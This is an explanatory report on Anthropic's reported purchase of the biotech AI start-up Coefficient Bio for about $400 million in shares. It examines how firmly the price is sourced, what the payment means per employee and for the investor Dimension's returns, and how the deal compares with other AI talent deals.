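# Anthropic's Purchase of Coefficient Bio: The $400 Million Price, the Payment in Shares and the IPO

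## What did Anthropic buy, and how firmly is the price established?

In early April 2026, two news outlets reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, had bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million. Coefficient, a New York start-up applying AI to biological research, was less than a year old and had fewer than ten staff and no publicly known product. Its owners reportedly took payment entirely in Anthropic shares. Anthropic was still a private company at the time and did not file publicly for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, until late October 2026.

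Neither company announced the deal when the reports appeared. The price became public through one anonymous source and one private letter that a journalist obtained, and most later press coverage of it is based on those two sources.

### The company and its founders

Press accounts name four founders. Two of them, Samuel Stanton and Nathan Frey, came from Prescient Design, the computational drug design unit of the biotechnology company Genentech. Both joined in June 2022, according to *Nathan Frey* and *Samuel Stanton*, short profiles they wrote for Genentech's site. Frey had a doctorate in materials science and came from a research post at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Stanton was finishing a doctorate at New York University on Bayesian machine learning (methods that track how uncertain a prediction is), with drug design among its applications.

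*Anthropic's $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) gives the fullest account of Frey and Stanton's work at Genentech. Frey led a group of machine-learning scientists, engineers and biologists working on biological foundation models, which are large models trained on broad biological data and then adapted to many tasks. Stanton worked on experimental design, which means choosing which experiment to run next, and contributed to two of the unit's software projects. TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal* cites a 2023 conference paper, *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, that lists both as authors. The paper's method trains a model to repair corrupted protein sequences, then steers each step of the repair towards sequences that a predictor scores well on a wanted property, such as binding to a target.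 Frey won an award at the 2024 ICLR machine-learning conference for a related technique. It adds noise to known protein sequences, searches for new candidates in the noisy data, where a search gets stuck less easily, and then removes the noise in a single step.

The other two founders came from the business side. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* lists Aris Theologis as chief executive. He was previously chief business officer at the protein-engineering company Evozyne and a vice president at Paragon Biosciences. It names Joyce Hong, a principal at Roivant Sciences for nearly five years, as another co-founder. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* described the team as nearly all former Genentech researchers, a claim that spread widely. Fierce Biotech found six employees listed in PitchBook, a database of private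 companies. If all four founders were among the six, and Theologis and Hong built their careers elsewhere, then at most four of the six came from Genentech. Buntz's wording, "most of them", is therefore safer.

Reports differ on what Coefficient Bio was building. The Information's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, the first report of the deal, described a platform that let AI plan drug research and development, manage regulatory strategy for clinical trials and identify new drug opportunities. *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal* (Newcomer, 2026) instead described AI models for biological research and a company pursuing "artificial superintelligence for science", meaning AI far more capable than human scientists. The two accounts could describe different layers of one system, with a planning tool built on specialised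 models, or they could be loose descriptions of something unfinished. The founders' publications fit Newcomer's account better, because they concern protein design, which has little to do with regulatory strategy.

Outsiders had almost no public information to check either description against. Coefficient Bio's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had the motto "Building for the future" but no public code. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* found no information about the platform on the company's website, and an email from BioSpace to the company bounced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) inferred what the technology did from a recruiting message that Stanton had posted in January. The Next Web noted that the company had disclosed no revenue.

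Sources also disagree, by weeks, about when Coefficient was founded. Newcomer wrote on 3 April 2026 that the company was "formally founded only eight months ago", which implies early August 2025. The Information dated the founding to "last fall". OncoDaily's *Anthropic’s $400M Bold Bet on Coefficient Bio Signals a Critical Shift* gives September 2025 but also calls the company barely eight months old, although September to early April is seven months at most. Fierce Biotech reports that Frey left his previous job in September 2025 (it names the employer as Biogen, which his Genentech profile and every other account contradict). The founders may have registered the company in August, with Frey starting full-time in September. This is a guess, but it fits all the accounts. The legal entity would then have been eight months old, and the full team would have worked together for perhaps seven.

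The staff joined Anthropic's Health Care Life Sciences group under Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who ran a diagnostics company before Anthropic hired him in 2025. The group makes tools for the biotech industry, from drug discovery to the marketing of finished drugs. It already had a product, Claude for Life Sciences, which Anthropic launched in October 2025.

The purchase appears to be an acquihire, in which one company buys another mainly to employ its people, not for its products or revenue. Coefficient had no reported revenue and no public product, and its team moved straight into an existing group. This is still an inference, because BioSpace pointed out that The Information's source did not specify what Coefficient would contribute, and Anthropic may have wanted models or data that outsiders haven't seen.

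### Where the $400 million comes from

The Information published its story at 5:03 p.m. Pacific time on 2 April 2026. It put the price at roughly $400 million, citing one person with knowledge of the deal, and did not mention how Anthropic was paying. Several later articles, including TechInformed's, credit The Information with reporting a stock deal, but that detail came from elsewhere.

The $400 million figure comes from the journalist Eric Newcomer, who runs a newsletter on venture capital. On 3 April he reported that he had obtained a letter from Dimension, a venture capital firm that owned about half of Coefficient, to its limited partners, the outside investors whose money it invests. Based on the letter, he gave the price as "just over $400 million in stock", and he posted the document for his paying subscribers. SiliconANGLE reported the same day that the price in the letter was more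 than $400 million in stock.

This letter is the best available evidence of the price. Dimension was a seller, so it knew what it had received, and misstating the sale to its own investors would invite legal trouble. But it also had a motive to make the sale look good. Dimension used the letter to advertise its return on the investment, and it was reportedly raising its third fund that spring. By July, according to BioPharma Dive, it had closed that fund at $800 million. Inventing the price would be a strange risk for a firm in that position, but using a generous share price to convert Anthropic stock into dollars would be much easier to defend.

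The two reports are slightly more likely to have separate sources than to share one, though both figures could have come from Dimension. The Information's source could have worked at Anthropic, Coefficient or Dimension, or could have been a Dimension investor who had the letter. The two stories appeared within a day of each other, as one would expect if the letter was circulating. But The Information also reported the headcount and a list of the tasks the platform performed, neither of which is in Newcomer's article, and it did not report the payment in shares, which someone reading from the letter would probably have mentioned.

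Two further confirmations add little evidence for the price. According to TechInformed, the technology news site TechCrunch had its own sources close to the transaction, who confirmed that the deal had closed but declined to comment on the amount. This corroborates the purchase but not the price. Fierce Biotech noted that PitchBook's entry for Coefficient lists the $400 million figure, but such databases take many of their deal values from news reports. A round number that matches two published stories is weak evidence of a third source.

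BioSpace found separate evidence for the purchase itself. In the days after the story broke, Stanton already described himself on LinkedIn as a full-time member of Anthropic's technical staff. So the deal happened, beyond reasonable doubt. The only evidence for the form of payment is one document from a party to the sale. That document also supports the amount, as does one anonymous person who may or may not be independent of it.

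Anthropic and Dimension both declined to comment to Newcomer, and neither Anthropic nor Coefficient had answered Fierce Biotech when it published. Anthropic usually announces its small acquisitions. It announced its purchase of Bun, which makes tools for programmers, in December 2025, and that of Vercept, which worked on AI that operates a computer, in February 2026. Later coverage does not suggest that Anthropic has since confirmed the terms of the Coefficient deal. On 20 October 2026, more than six months later, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) still credited the figure of roughly $400 million to The Information, not to Anthropic. BioPharma Dive repeated the number in July without a source and called the start-up "Coefficient Labs". Neither article adds evidence for the price.

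Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, making the financial disclosures required of companies that want to list their shares in the United States. Two parts of such a filing could show what Anthropic paid for Coefficient. The first is a list of the unregistered shares the company has issued over the previous three years, with dates and what it received in return. This would cover shares issued to Coefficient's owners in the spring of 2026. The second is the notes to the accounts that describe acquisitions. A figure for Coefficient in either part would be more authoritative than any press report. But neither part has to list the deal separately, because companies may group small purchases together, and $400 million is small for Anthropic.

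Even an official figure might not match Dimension's. If some of the founders' shares depend on their staying at Anthropic, American accounting rules treat those shares as pay for future work and exclude them from the purchase price. Dimension's letter could include them in its total, so a lower number in the accounts would not prove the letter wrong.

### What $400 million in shares amounts to

A private company's share price comes from funding rounds rather than daily trading. In a round, the company agrees on a price per share with a group of investors and sells them new shares at that price. Multiplying the price by the total number of shares, including the new ones, gives the post-money valuation. Subtracting the cash just raised gives the pre-money valuation.

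Anthropic's last funding round before the Coefficient deal was its Series G, in February 2026. It raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, according to The Next Web. The pre-money valuation was therefore $350 billion, and the new investors received 30/380 of the company, or 7.9%. The $380 billion figure applies the price they paid per share to all the other shares, which were not for sale in that round. It also values every share equally, although investors in such rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack.

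With that valuation the size of the Coefficient payment is a single division:

$400 million ÷ $380,000 million = 0.00105, or about 0.105%

The Next Web and Buntz both round this to 0.1% and call it dilution, the fall in existing holders' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. Strictly, dilution is calculated on the total after the new shares are issued, so the divisor should be $380.4 billion, but the result still rounds to 0.105%. A shareholder with exactly 1% of Anthropic before the deal would have had 0.99895% after it. The February round had diluted existing holders about 75 times as much.

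"Just over" $400 million is imprecise, but even at $420 million the sellers' stake in Anthropic would be only 0.11%. The choice of share price could matter much more. The calculation assumes that Anthropic and the sellers valued the stock in April at February's price. That would be a natural choice, since the round was only weeks old, but no published account confirms it. If they had agreed on a price that implied a company worth twice as much, $400 million would have bought about 0.05% of Anthropic.

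Anthropic stated on the cover of its prospectus that its Class A shares had no public market before the offering, so no market quotation could establish their value. Coefficient's owners received shares, and the $400 million is the number of those shares multiplied by a price somebody chose. The press reports give the total but neither the number of shares nor the price per share.

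## Who received the shares, and what does the price per employee mean?

Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, according to The Information's source. The $400 million price therefore comes to at least $44.4 million per employee, the figure for a team of nine. With the six employees listed in PitchBook, it comes to $66.7 million.

Either number measures what Anthropic paid for each person who joined it. The employees received far less, because Dimension owned about half of Coefficient. If the owners split the proceeds in proportion to their stakes, Dimension received about $200 million in Anthropic shares and the other owners shared the remaining $200 million.

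### How the other half divides

If nine people split $200 million equally, each would receive $22.2 million. That is the highest possible average for a team of nine, because any stake in Coefficient held by advisers or smaller investors would lower it. For a team of six, the highest possible average is $33.3 million.

Nobody has published a list of Coefficient's shareholders, but an equal split is very unlikely. Founders usually keep most of the shares that investors don't own, while early employees often get around 1% of the company or less. If, hypothetically, the four founders together owned 45% of Coefficient and five other employees owned 1% each, the founders would have received $45 million each on average and the other employees $4 million each. The average across all nine would still be $22.2 million, which is far from either amount.

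The $44 million figure is better for judging what the team cost Anthropic, which had to buy out Dimension as well as the staff. The $22 million average is closer to a measure that can be compared with the pay an AI company might offer a researcher, though it is still rough.

Dimension's share of the proceeds may also have differed slightly from its share of the company. If it held preferred shares, as venture investors usually do, it was entitled to get its money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. Most contracts make the investor choose between taking its money back and converting to ordinary shares. At a price of $400 million, Dimension would have received far more by converting, which would have given it half. Some contracts let the investor take its money back and also share in the rest. If Dimension had invested $10 million on those terms, it would have received that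 $10 million plus half of the remaining $390 million, or $205 million.

### How Dimension came to own half the company

Half is a large stake for one venture firm. In a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding round, investors commonly get about a fifth of the company. To get half in a single purchase of new shares, an investor has to put in as much cash as the company was already worth. An investor who pays $5 million for half, for example, is also valuing the founders' plans, skills and work so far at $5 million. Founders sometimes accept this when they have no company yet, but rarely would once they have an established business.

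A venture firm commonly comes to own a large part of a new company in one of two ways. The firm may create the company itself, picking the idea, recruiting the founders and paying the first bills in return for the shares. Or the founders may start the company and the firm provide nearly all of its early money, at a low valuation or over several rounds. Biotechnology investors often combine money with practical work. BioWorld reported in 2024 that one such investor, Curie.bio, typically puts $5 million to $10 million into a new company and then helps to run its drug discovery programme.

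Dimension does both kinds of investing. Its founders are Adam Goulburn and Zavain Dar, previously of Lux Capital, and Nan Li, previously of Obvious Ventures. Mathews (2023) reported in Fortune that they left those firms in March 2022 and closed a first fund of $350 million that December. BioPharma Dive said the new firm was set up to "start and back" young biotechnology companies. A second fund of $500 million followed, and according to Fierce Biotech's *The 2nd Dimension*, the firm also set up its own research group. But many of its investments are conventional. It co-led the seed round of Chai Discovery, which uses AI to design drugs, and led a later round for the longevity company NewLimit.

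No published account says that Dimension created Coefficient. Newcomer called the start-up "Dimension-backed", and BioPharma Dive also described it as backed by Dimension, which could be true whether Dimension created the company or only invested in it. The size of the stake and the age of the company suggest that Dimension was involved at or near the beginning, because building up half of a company through ordinary funding rounds usually takes longer than eight months.

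### What a 38,513% return means

Dimension's letter to its investors reported an internal rate of return (IRR) of 38,513% on Coefficient. The IRR is the yearly rate of growth that turns an investor's payments into its proceeds, given the dates of each. When there is one payment and one receipt, the relationship is:

proceeds ÷ cost = (1 + IRR)^t

where t is the holding time in years. As a plain number, 38,513% is 385.13, so the multiple Dimension earned on its money is 386.13^t.

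Over a full year, that would mean 386 times the original investment. But Coefficient had formally existed for only about eight months, or two-thirds of a year, so the multiple would be 386.13 to the power of two-thirds, or about 53. A stake worth $200 million would then have cost about $3.8 million. If the investment was made later, the multiple would be lower and the cost higher. JBizNews' *Anthropic Acquires Stealth Startup Coefficient Bio For $400 Million* also gives the September founding date, which would limit the holding time to about seven months.

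| Holding time | Multiple of the money invested | Implied cost of a $200 million stake | Implied value of all of Coefficient when Dimension invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 53 | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| 7 months | 32 | $6.2 million | $12 million |
| 6 months | 20 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 3 months | 4.4 | $45 million | $90 million |

These costs are all inferences, because published accounts of the deal do not give the amount or date of Dimension's investment. The costs also depend on the $200 million figure, which is half of an approximate price.

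In July 2026 Dimension said that its investments ranged from the "single digit millions" to more than $50 million, according to BioPharma Dive. Every row falls within that range, so it doesn't settle which row is right. The first three rows are more plausible than the last. Paying $4 million to $10 million for half of a newly formed company is in line with how biotechnology investors start companies. In the last row, the three-month case, Dimension would have paid $45 million in about January 2026. Founders who could raise that much would probably not have had to give up half of their company.

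Dimension could still have invested more than $10 million in total if it paid in instalments, as venture firms often do, because money invested early has a disproportionate effect on the IRR. If it had invested $2 million at the founding and another $21 million three months before the sale, the IRR would be about the same, but the total would be $23 million and the overall multiple less than nine.

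The percentage is so large mainly because IRR converts a gain made over a few months into a yearly rate. An investor who doubles their money in a year has an IRR of 100%. Doubling it in six months gives 300%, because the gain is compounded as if the money would double again in the next six. Doubling it in three months gives 1,500%, and in one month 409,500%. Dimension's annualised rate is what it would earn if it put all its proceeds into another investment as successful as Coefficient every eight months, which nobody expects it to do.

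A longer holding time lowers the IRR. If Dimension had taken five years to earn 53 times its money, which would still be an outstanding result in venture capital, the IRR would have been about 121%. Over ten years it would have been 49%. The same multiple gives roughly 90,000% over seven months and 20,000% over nine. Readers therefore can't tell much about how good the investment was from the 38,513% IRR unless they know the dates.

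They also depend on the value Dimension put on its Anthropic shares. If the shares were worth half as much, the eight-month multiple would fall from 53 to about 27 and the IRR to roughly 13,600%.

The Next Web took the percentage as a sign of how fast investors are repricing early scientific bets on AI. The multiple supports that reading if it really was about 53, but annualising the multiple adds no further evidence.

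The dollar amount is more informative for Dimension's investors. The Coefficient investment probably came from the $500 million second fund, since the firm had raised its first fund years earlier and did not close its third until after the sale. If so, this one investment produced shares worth about 40% of the fund within months, and if it cost $3.8 million, it used less than 1% of the fund's money.

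### How much of the price is pay for future work?

A headline price can include payment that the sellers have not yet earned. To keep the staff after an acquihire, the buyer often requires some of their shares to vest, which means they earn those shares over time and lose the unearned part if they leave. Investors' shares normally don't have this condition because investors don't work for the company.

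A founder who owned 10% of Coefficient, for example, would be due $40 million in Anthropic shares. With no vesting, the founder would own all the shares on the day of the sale and could resign without losing any. If half of them vested evenly over four years, the founder would receive $20 million at the sale and $5 million a year after that. Leaving after one year would mean keeping $25 million and losing $15 million. In that case, the $20 million received at the sale is payment for the company, and the other $20 million is much like a salary paid in shares.

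At one extreme, the staff's entire $200 million might vest over four years. For nine people, that would be $50 million a year, or about $5.6 million each. In that case, Anthropic would have paid $200 million for the company, all of it to Dimension, and the other $200 million would be pay for the staff.

Buyers can also grant incoming staff new shares on top of those they exchange for the company. If the reported $400 million included $100 million of such grants, Coefficient's shareholders would have received only $300 million, and Dimension's half would be $150 million. The staff's total would rise to $250 million, or $27.8 million each for nine people. If Anthropic made such grants and the $400 million excluded them, the team cost it more than the reported price.

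Press coverage of the Coefficient deal mentions no vesting terms, retention grants or performance conditions. Anthropic mentioned the purchase in its October 2026 prospectus. The passage quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026) lists "acquiring Coefficient Bio", hiring industry experts and building a molecular biology laboratory as ways Anthropic had invested in life sciences expertise. The passage gives no price or terms.

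Some vesting is nevertheless likely. The prospectus presents the deal as a way to gain expertise, and paying everything upfront would have given the people with that expertise little financial reason to stay. Coefficient was also less than a year old, and start-up employees commonly earn their shares over four years, receiving none until they have worked for one. Founders' terms vary more, but investors usually insist on some vesting for them too. The buyer of such a young company commonly replaces unvested shares with unvested shares of its own, unless the original contracts let the staff keep everything in a sale. So at least part of the staff's $200 million probably depended on their staying at Anthropic, though no public evidence shows how much.

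## How does the price compare with other deals for small AI teams?

Anthropic paid at least $44 million per employee for Coefficient, far more than the $1 million or less per engineer that buyers typically paid in the first wave of acquihires, around 2011. The price looks much less unusual beside the AI deals of 2025 and 2026. Rough calculations are possible for three of those deals, using a reported price and a staff count, and each buyer probably paid more per recruit than Anthropic's $44 million minimum. However, those buyers also got technology licences, so the figures aren't fully comparable.

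### The acquihires of the early 2010s

Technology companies began buying start-ups for their engineers in large numbers around 2011. A press report that Low (2012) reposted on his blog put the usual total at about $3 million to $6 million. Helft reported in *Looking for talent?* (New York Times, May 2011) that these deals were typically priced per head, and quoted a Facebook executive, Vaughan Smith, who valued an engineer at $500,000 to $1 million. The usual total would have bought three to twelve engineers at those rates, and a team of nine would have cost $4.5 million to $9 million. Anthropic paid 44 to 89 times as much as that, and general inflation since 2011 accounts for a factor of only about 1.5.

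The companies sold in earlier deals closely resembled Coefficient. In a course paper at the Wharton business school, Bhargava and Venugopalan (2013) described buyers paying millions for very young companies without revenue. Fortune's *Attack of the acqui-hires* (2012) called the engineers the primary assets in such deals.

The sellers were usually in a much weaker position, however. *Buying Teams* (Sawicki, 2015), a law review article, placed the typical acquihire between a start-up's early funding rounds, when the company seemed likely to run out of money before it could launch a product. Founders who expect to close anyway will accept a low price. Nothing published suggests that Coefficient was in this position. Its main investor had raised a $500 million fund, and the founders could probably have found more money if talks with Anthropic had failed.

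Sawicki divides the cost of an acquihire into two pools. The compensation pool goes to the engineers as pay for joining the buyer, and the deal consideration pool goes to the start-up's shareholders, including its outside investors. The shareholders' pool is odd because start-up employees are usually free to resign, and investors don't own their future work. The buyer could therefore hire the whole team directly and share the savings with the engineers.

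Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed founders, investors, buyers and lawyers to find out why this rarely happened. Their main answer was social pressure. Engineers who abandon their investors may struggle to raise money for their next company, because investors ask each other for references. Tax is another reason, since engineers who sell shares can take some of their money as capital gains instead of wages. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the price between engineers and investors, but predicted that investors would come to expect their money back.

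Dimension presumably received about half the price. If it invested $4 million to $10 million, a money-back rule would have given it at most 2.5%. Any large shareholder gets a payout in proportion to its stake when a buyer wants the company enough to pay for all of it. The law may also have made hiring the team directly riskier than in the cases Coyle and Polsky studied. They limited their argument to California, which refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Coefficient was in New York, where courts enforce some of these agreements, although nobody has published its employment contracts.

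A company that buys a start-up for its staff may also get its patents. Sawicki traced the patents in 63 acquihires from 2011 and 2012 and found that they nearly always went to the buyer along with the engineers, even when the buyer had no use for the start-up's other assets. Outsiders can't yet do the same for Coefficient, because American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months after filing. Anything the company filed after its founding in August 2025 would become public in February 2027 at the earliest.

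Google bought the London AI research company DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $400 million, according to *DeepMind's $400M Acquisition Powers Google's Gemini Push* (Blake, 2026). That matches Coefficient's headline price, but it is about $550 million in 2026 dollars. DeepMind went on to build AlphaFold 2, which solved the problem of predicting protein structures in 2020. People remember DeepMind because it succeeded, so the deal shows how well such a purchase can turn out but provides little evidence of how well one usually does.

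### Recent deals with a price and a headcount

In many of the large AI deals since 2024, the buyer has paid to license a start-up's technology and hired some of its staff instead of buying the company, which continues without them. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* notes that this arrangement avoids the regulatory review that a purchase can bring. The licences are often non-exclusive, so the start-up may sell the same technology to others.

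In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia paid $20 billion on these terms to Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*, said the company had not acquired Groq, only licensed its technology and hired engineers. California Insider's *Nvidia Strikes Tech-and-Talent Deal With AI Startup Groq* cites a PitchBook figure of roughly 485 for Groq's total staff. If all of them had joined Nvidia, the price would have been $41.2 million per recruit. Groq kept operating, so Nvidia hired fewer people and paid more for each. The price per recruit would exceed Coefficient's $44.4 million if Nvidia hired fewer than 450 people.

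Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a developer of AI coding models, followed in August 2026. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory, the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 employees. That is $55.0 million per offer. If only 90 people accept, the cost per recruit would rise to $66.7 million, the same as for Coefficient's team of six. These figures exclude the $1 billion Nvidia is also investing in Poolside, because it gets shares in return.

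The evidence for Poolside's terms is the same kind as that for Coefficient's price. Newcomer obtained a letter Poolside had sent its investors. *Nvidia to pay US$6B to Inovia-backed Poolside AI to license tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) repeats the terms from that letter, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

Mechanize is the closest match to Coefficient in age and size. Three former researchers from Epoch AI, an institute that measures the capabilities of AI models, launched it in April 2025. It builds training environments for coding agents, each with a task, working code and a program that grades the result. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for a non-exclusive licence and some of the company's 35 or so employees. Dividing $1.5 billion among all 35 gives about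 $42.9 million each. If Google hired 33 or fewer, it would pay more than $44.4 million per recruit.

Google has since completed the deal, according to another Business Insider report cited in Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The $1.5 billion figure is from the August talks, so the final price may differ.

| Date | Buyer | Target | Price | Staff who moved | Price per employee | Payment | What else the price bought |
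|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | Fewer than 485 | More than $41 million | Licence fee | Non-exclusive licence to chip technology |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Coefficient Bio | Just over $400 million | Six to nine | $44 million to $67 million | Anthropic shares | The whole company, with any unreleased models and data |
| August 2026 | Google | Mechanize | More than $1.5 billion (in talks) | Some of about 35 | More than $43 million | Licence fee and hiring | Non-exclusive licence to training technology |
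| August 2026 | Nvidia | Poolside | $6 billion | 109 offers | $55 million | Licence fee | Non-exclusive licence to model-building software |

Two of these deals came four months after Anthropic's, so they can't have influenced what it paid, but they show that other large buyers were soon willing to pay similar amounts. Competition for AI companies was strong in 2026. In *Why Big Tech is Suddenly Paying Up for Startups*, Lessin describes bankers asking her about a rumoured nine suitors, a record, for OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between AI models.

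### Deals with no reliable headcount

Several better-known deals have a reported price but no firm count of the people who moved. They can still be compared with Coefficient, which cost $44.4 million per person if it had nine people. Dividing another deal's price by $44.4 million gives the number of recruits at which the two deals would have cost the same per person. If the buyer hired more people than that, it paid less for each.

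Microsoft almost certainly paid less per recruit in its 2024 deal with Inflection, a chatbot developer, than Anthropic did for Coefficient Bio. Microsoft paid $650 million, mainly to get Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his research team, according to Founders Forum Group's *AI Acquihires* (2025). At that total, Microsoft would have matched Anthropic's price per recruit if it had hired 15 people. About 70% of Inflection's staff went with Suleyman, according to FastAIJobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map*, a deal list on a recruitment site. If that was 15 people, Inflection had a staff of about 21. It almost certainly had more, because it trained its own models and ran a consumer product.

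Amazon's August 2024 deal with the robotics company Covariant cost about $400 million in total, roughly the same as Coefficient. According to FastAIJobs, Amazon took a licence, the founders and a quarter of the staff. Covariant probably had more than 36 employees, in which case a quarter would be more than nine people and the price per recruit would also be lower than Coefficient's.

Two of Google's deals are harder to compare with Anthropic's. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and the leaders of Windsurf, which made a code editor. It paid more per person than Anthropic if it hired fewer than 54 people. For the August 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI, the equivalent figure is between 56 and 61, because FastAIJobs gives a price of $2.7 billion and Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Acqui-Hire Wave*, gives $2.5 billion. S&P Global (2025) found that Character.AI had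 roughly 150 employees by early 2025, so Google left a sizeable company behind. If Google hired only the founders and a few dozen colleagues, it paid more per person than Anthropic did.

Meta's deal with the data company Scale AI in June 2025 doesn't suit this test. Meta paid $14.8 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $30 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work for Meta. The investor Heavybit argues that hiring Wang was the purpose of the deal. Even if it was, Meta also got nearly half of a working company, and counting the whole price as the cost of hiring him would treat that stake as worthless.

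Anthropic's other purchases would be the fairest comparison, since the buyer is the same. It bought Humanloop before Bun and Vercept, according to Heavybit, and later bought Stainless, which PrivSource lists alongside Coefficient. Anthropic said it wanted Bun to speed up work on its coding product and Vercept to improve Claude's use of computers, according to TechInformed. But the press accounts of the Coefficient deal that mention these purchases don't give their prices, so they can't show whether Anthropic paid more for biologists than it usually pays for software teams. The largest reported figure for a purchase Anthropic considered is $6 billion for the AI company Decart, which it decided against, according to *Big Tech AI Acquisitions Surge With Google's $32B Wiz Deal* (Blake, 2026).

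### How the ranking changes with the measure

The Coefficient deal can look small or very large, depending on the measure. Poolside and Mechanize are useful comparisons because each differs from Coefficient in its own way.

Nvidia's $6 billion price for Poolside is 15 times Anthropic's $400 million price for Coefficient. Per person, the prices are much closer, at $55.0 million for Poolside and $44.4 million to $66.7 million for Coefficient. Which company cost more per person depends on Coefficient's headcount, which no outsider can confirm. Poolside was 24% more expensive if Coefficient had nine employees, and Coefficient was 21% more expensive if it had six.

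The two deals are also similar as a share of the buyer's value. Coefficient's owners received about 0.105% of Anthropic at its February valuation. Nvidia's $6 billion deal equals 0.12% of the $5 trillion market value it first reached in October 2025.

Mechanize also cost nearly four times as much as Coefficient in total. Which deal cost more per person depends on how many people Google hired. If it hired 20, it paid $75 million for each, which is more than Anthropic paid per person on any count of Coefficient's staff. If it hired all 35, it paid $42.9 million for each, slightly less than Anthropic paid.

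Coefficient was the larger deal as a share of the buyer's value. Anthropic gave up 0.105% of itself for fewer than ten people. The $1.5 billion Google paid for Mechanize was less than half that percentage of the value of its parent company, Alphabet, which was worth more than $2.8 trillion.

A fair comparison also has to use the buyer's valuation at the time of the deal. By June 2026 Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, a figure Rolfes (2026) examined for PitchBook in *Anthropic*. At that valuation, a $400 million purchase would have cost only 0.04% of the company.

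Coefficient's price stands out most when compared with the start-up's own earlier valuation. Groq was valued at about $6.9 billion in its September 2025 funding round, and Nvidia paid 2.9 times that three months later. Mechanize had announced a valuation of $500 million earlier in 2026, and Google's reported price was three times as high. If Dimension invested six to eight months before the sale, Anthropic paid 20 to 53 times Dimension's valuation of Coefficient. A twentyfold rise in half a year is rare even for a start-up that is doing well, though timing explains part of the gap. Dimension probably invested when Coefficient was little more than a plan, whereas Groq and Mechanize already had technology to show when their investors valued them.

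The price was 0.1% of Anthropic's value, a small cost to its existing shareholders. The price per employee is more useful for judging whether Anthropic overpaid, because it shows how much value each recruit would have to add.

### Pay offers to individual researchers

Anthropic could also have compared the price with the cost of hiring top researchers one at a time. The highest reported offer is Meta's to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The website TensorFeed puts it at $1.5 billion over six years, or about $250 million a year. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) confirms that Tulloch left for Meta in 2025 but doesn't mention his pay. Meta disputed the reported terms when they first appeared. TensorFeed notes that the yearly figure also ignores vesting conditions and depends on assumptions about the share price. It is best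 read as the most that Tulloch might have earned.

The Coefficient staff's half of the price comes to at most $22.2 million each for nine people, or about $5.6 million a year over four years. Tulloch's reported package is 45 times as large per year. At his rate, the full $400 million, including Dimension's half, would pay one researcher for about 19 months.

TensorFeed puts the average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about $17 million a year. The average Coefficient employee would have earned a third of that. A founder who received $45 million in the hypothetical split of the shares would have earned about $11 million a year.

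These amounts are very high for scientists at a company with no product, but well below the top of the market for AI researchers in 2025. The comparison with Tulloch makes Anthropic's price look modest, because his is the most extreme offer on record and was for work on general AI models, where demand for researchers has been greatest. The pay of machine-learning scientists who specialise in protein design would be a better comparison, but no comparable figures are public.

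### What a price per employee leaves out

The price per employee treats everything the buyer paid as the cost of its recruits, which is too simple for the licensing deals, since they also cover software. If half of Nvidia's $6 billion was a fair price for Poolside's software, the people cost $27.5 million each, well below Coefficient's minimum. Outsiders can't tell how much of the fee the software is worth. Amir Efrati of The Information, quoted by The Next Web, wrote that it was unclear why Nvidia was paying so much for the licence.

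The error can also make the price per person look too low. Amazon paid the AI company Adept a licence fee of about $25 million in June 2024 and hired two-thirds of its staff, according to FastAIJobs. It also paid hiring bonuses, which probably made up most of what it spent on the recruits, so dividing the licence fee by the number of recruits would give a very low figure.

Products and customers distort the comparison in a similar way. In November 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Rune for a reported $375 million, close to what Anthropic paid for Coefficient. According to *Salesforce to buy military AI startup Rune for a reported $375m* (Dina, 2026), Rune already has software that helps the US Army and Marines plan frontline supplies. Salesforce is therefore paying partly for a working product and its military customers. Coefficient had neither, as far as outsiders know, so more of its price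 must be for the team and its unpublished work. Anthropic got all of that work for itself, whereas Google and Nvidia licensed technology that the start-ups could still sell to others.

The split between staff and investors differs too. Poolside told its investors that it would distribute the $6 billion to them by the end of 2027. The 109 people with job offers will receive some of that money only through any shares they own in Poolside. Nvidia has to pay them separately for their work, so its cost per recruit is above $55 million. Anthropic's cost per recruit could also be higher than the reported price implies, if it gave the Coefficient team new shares on top of that price.

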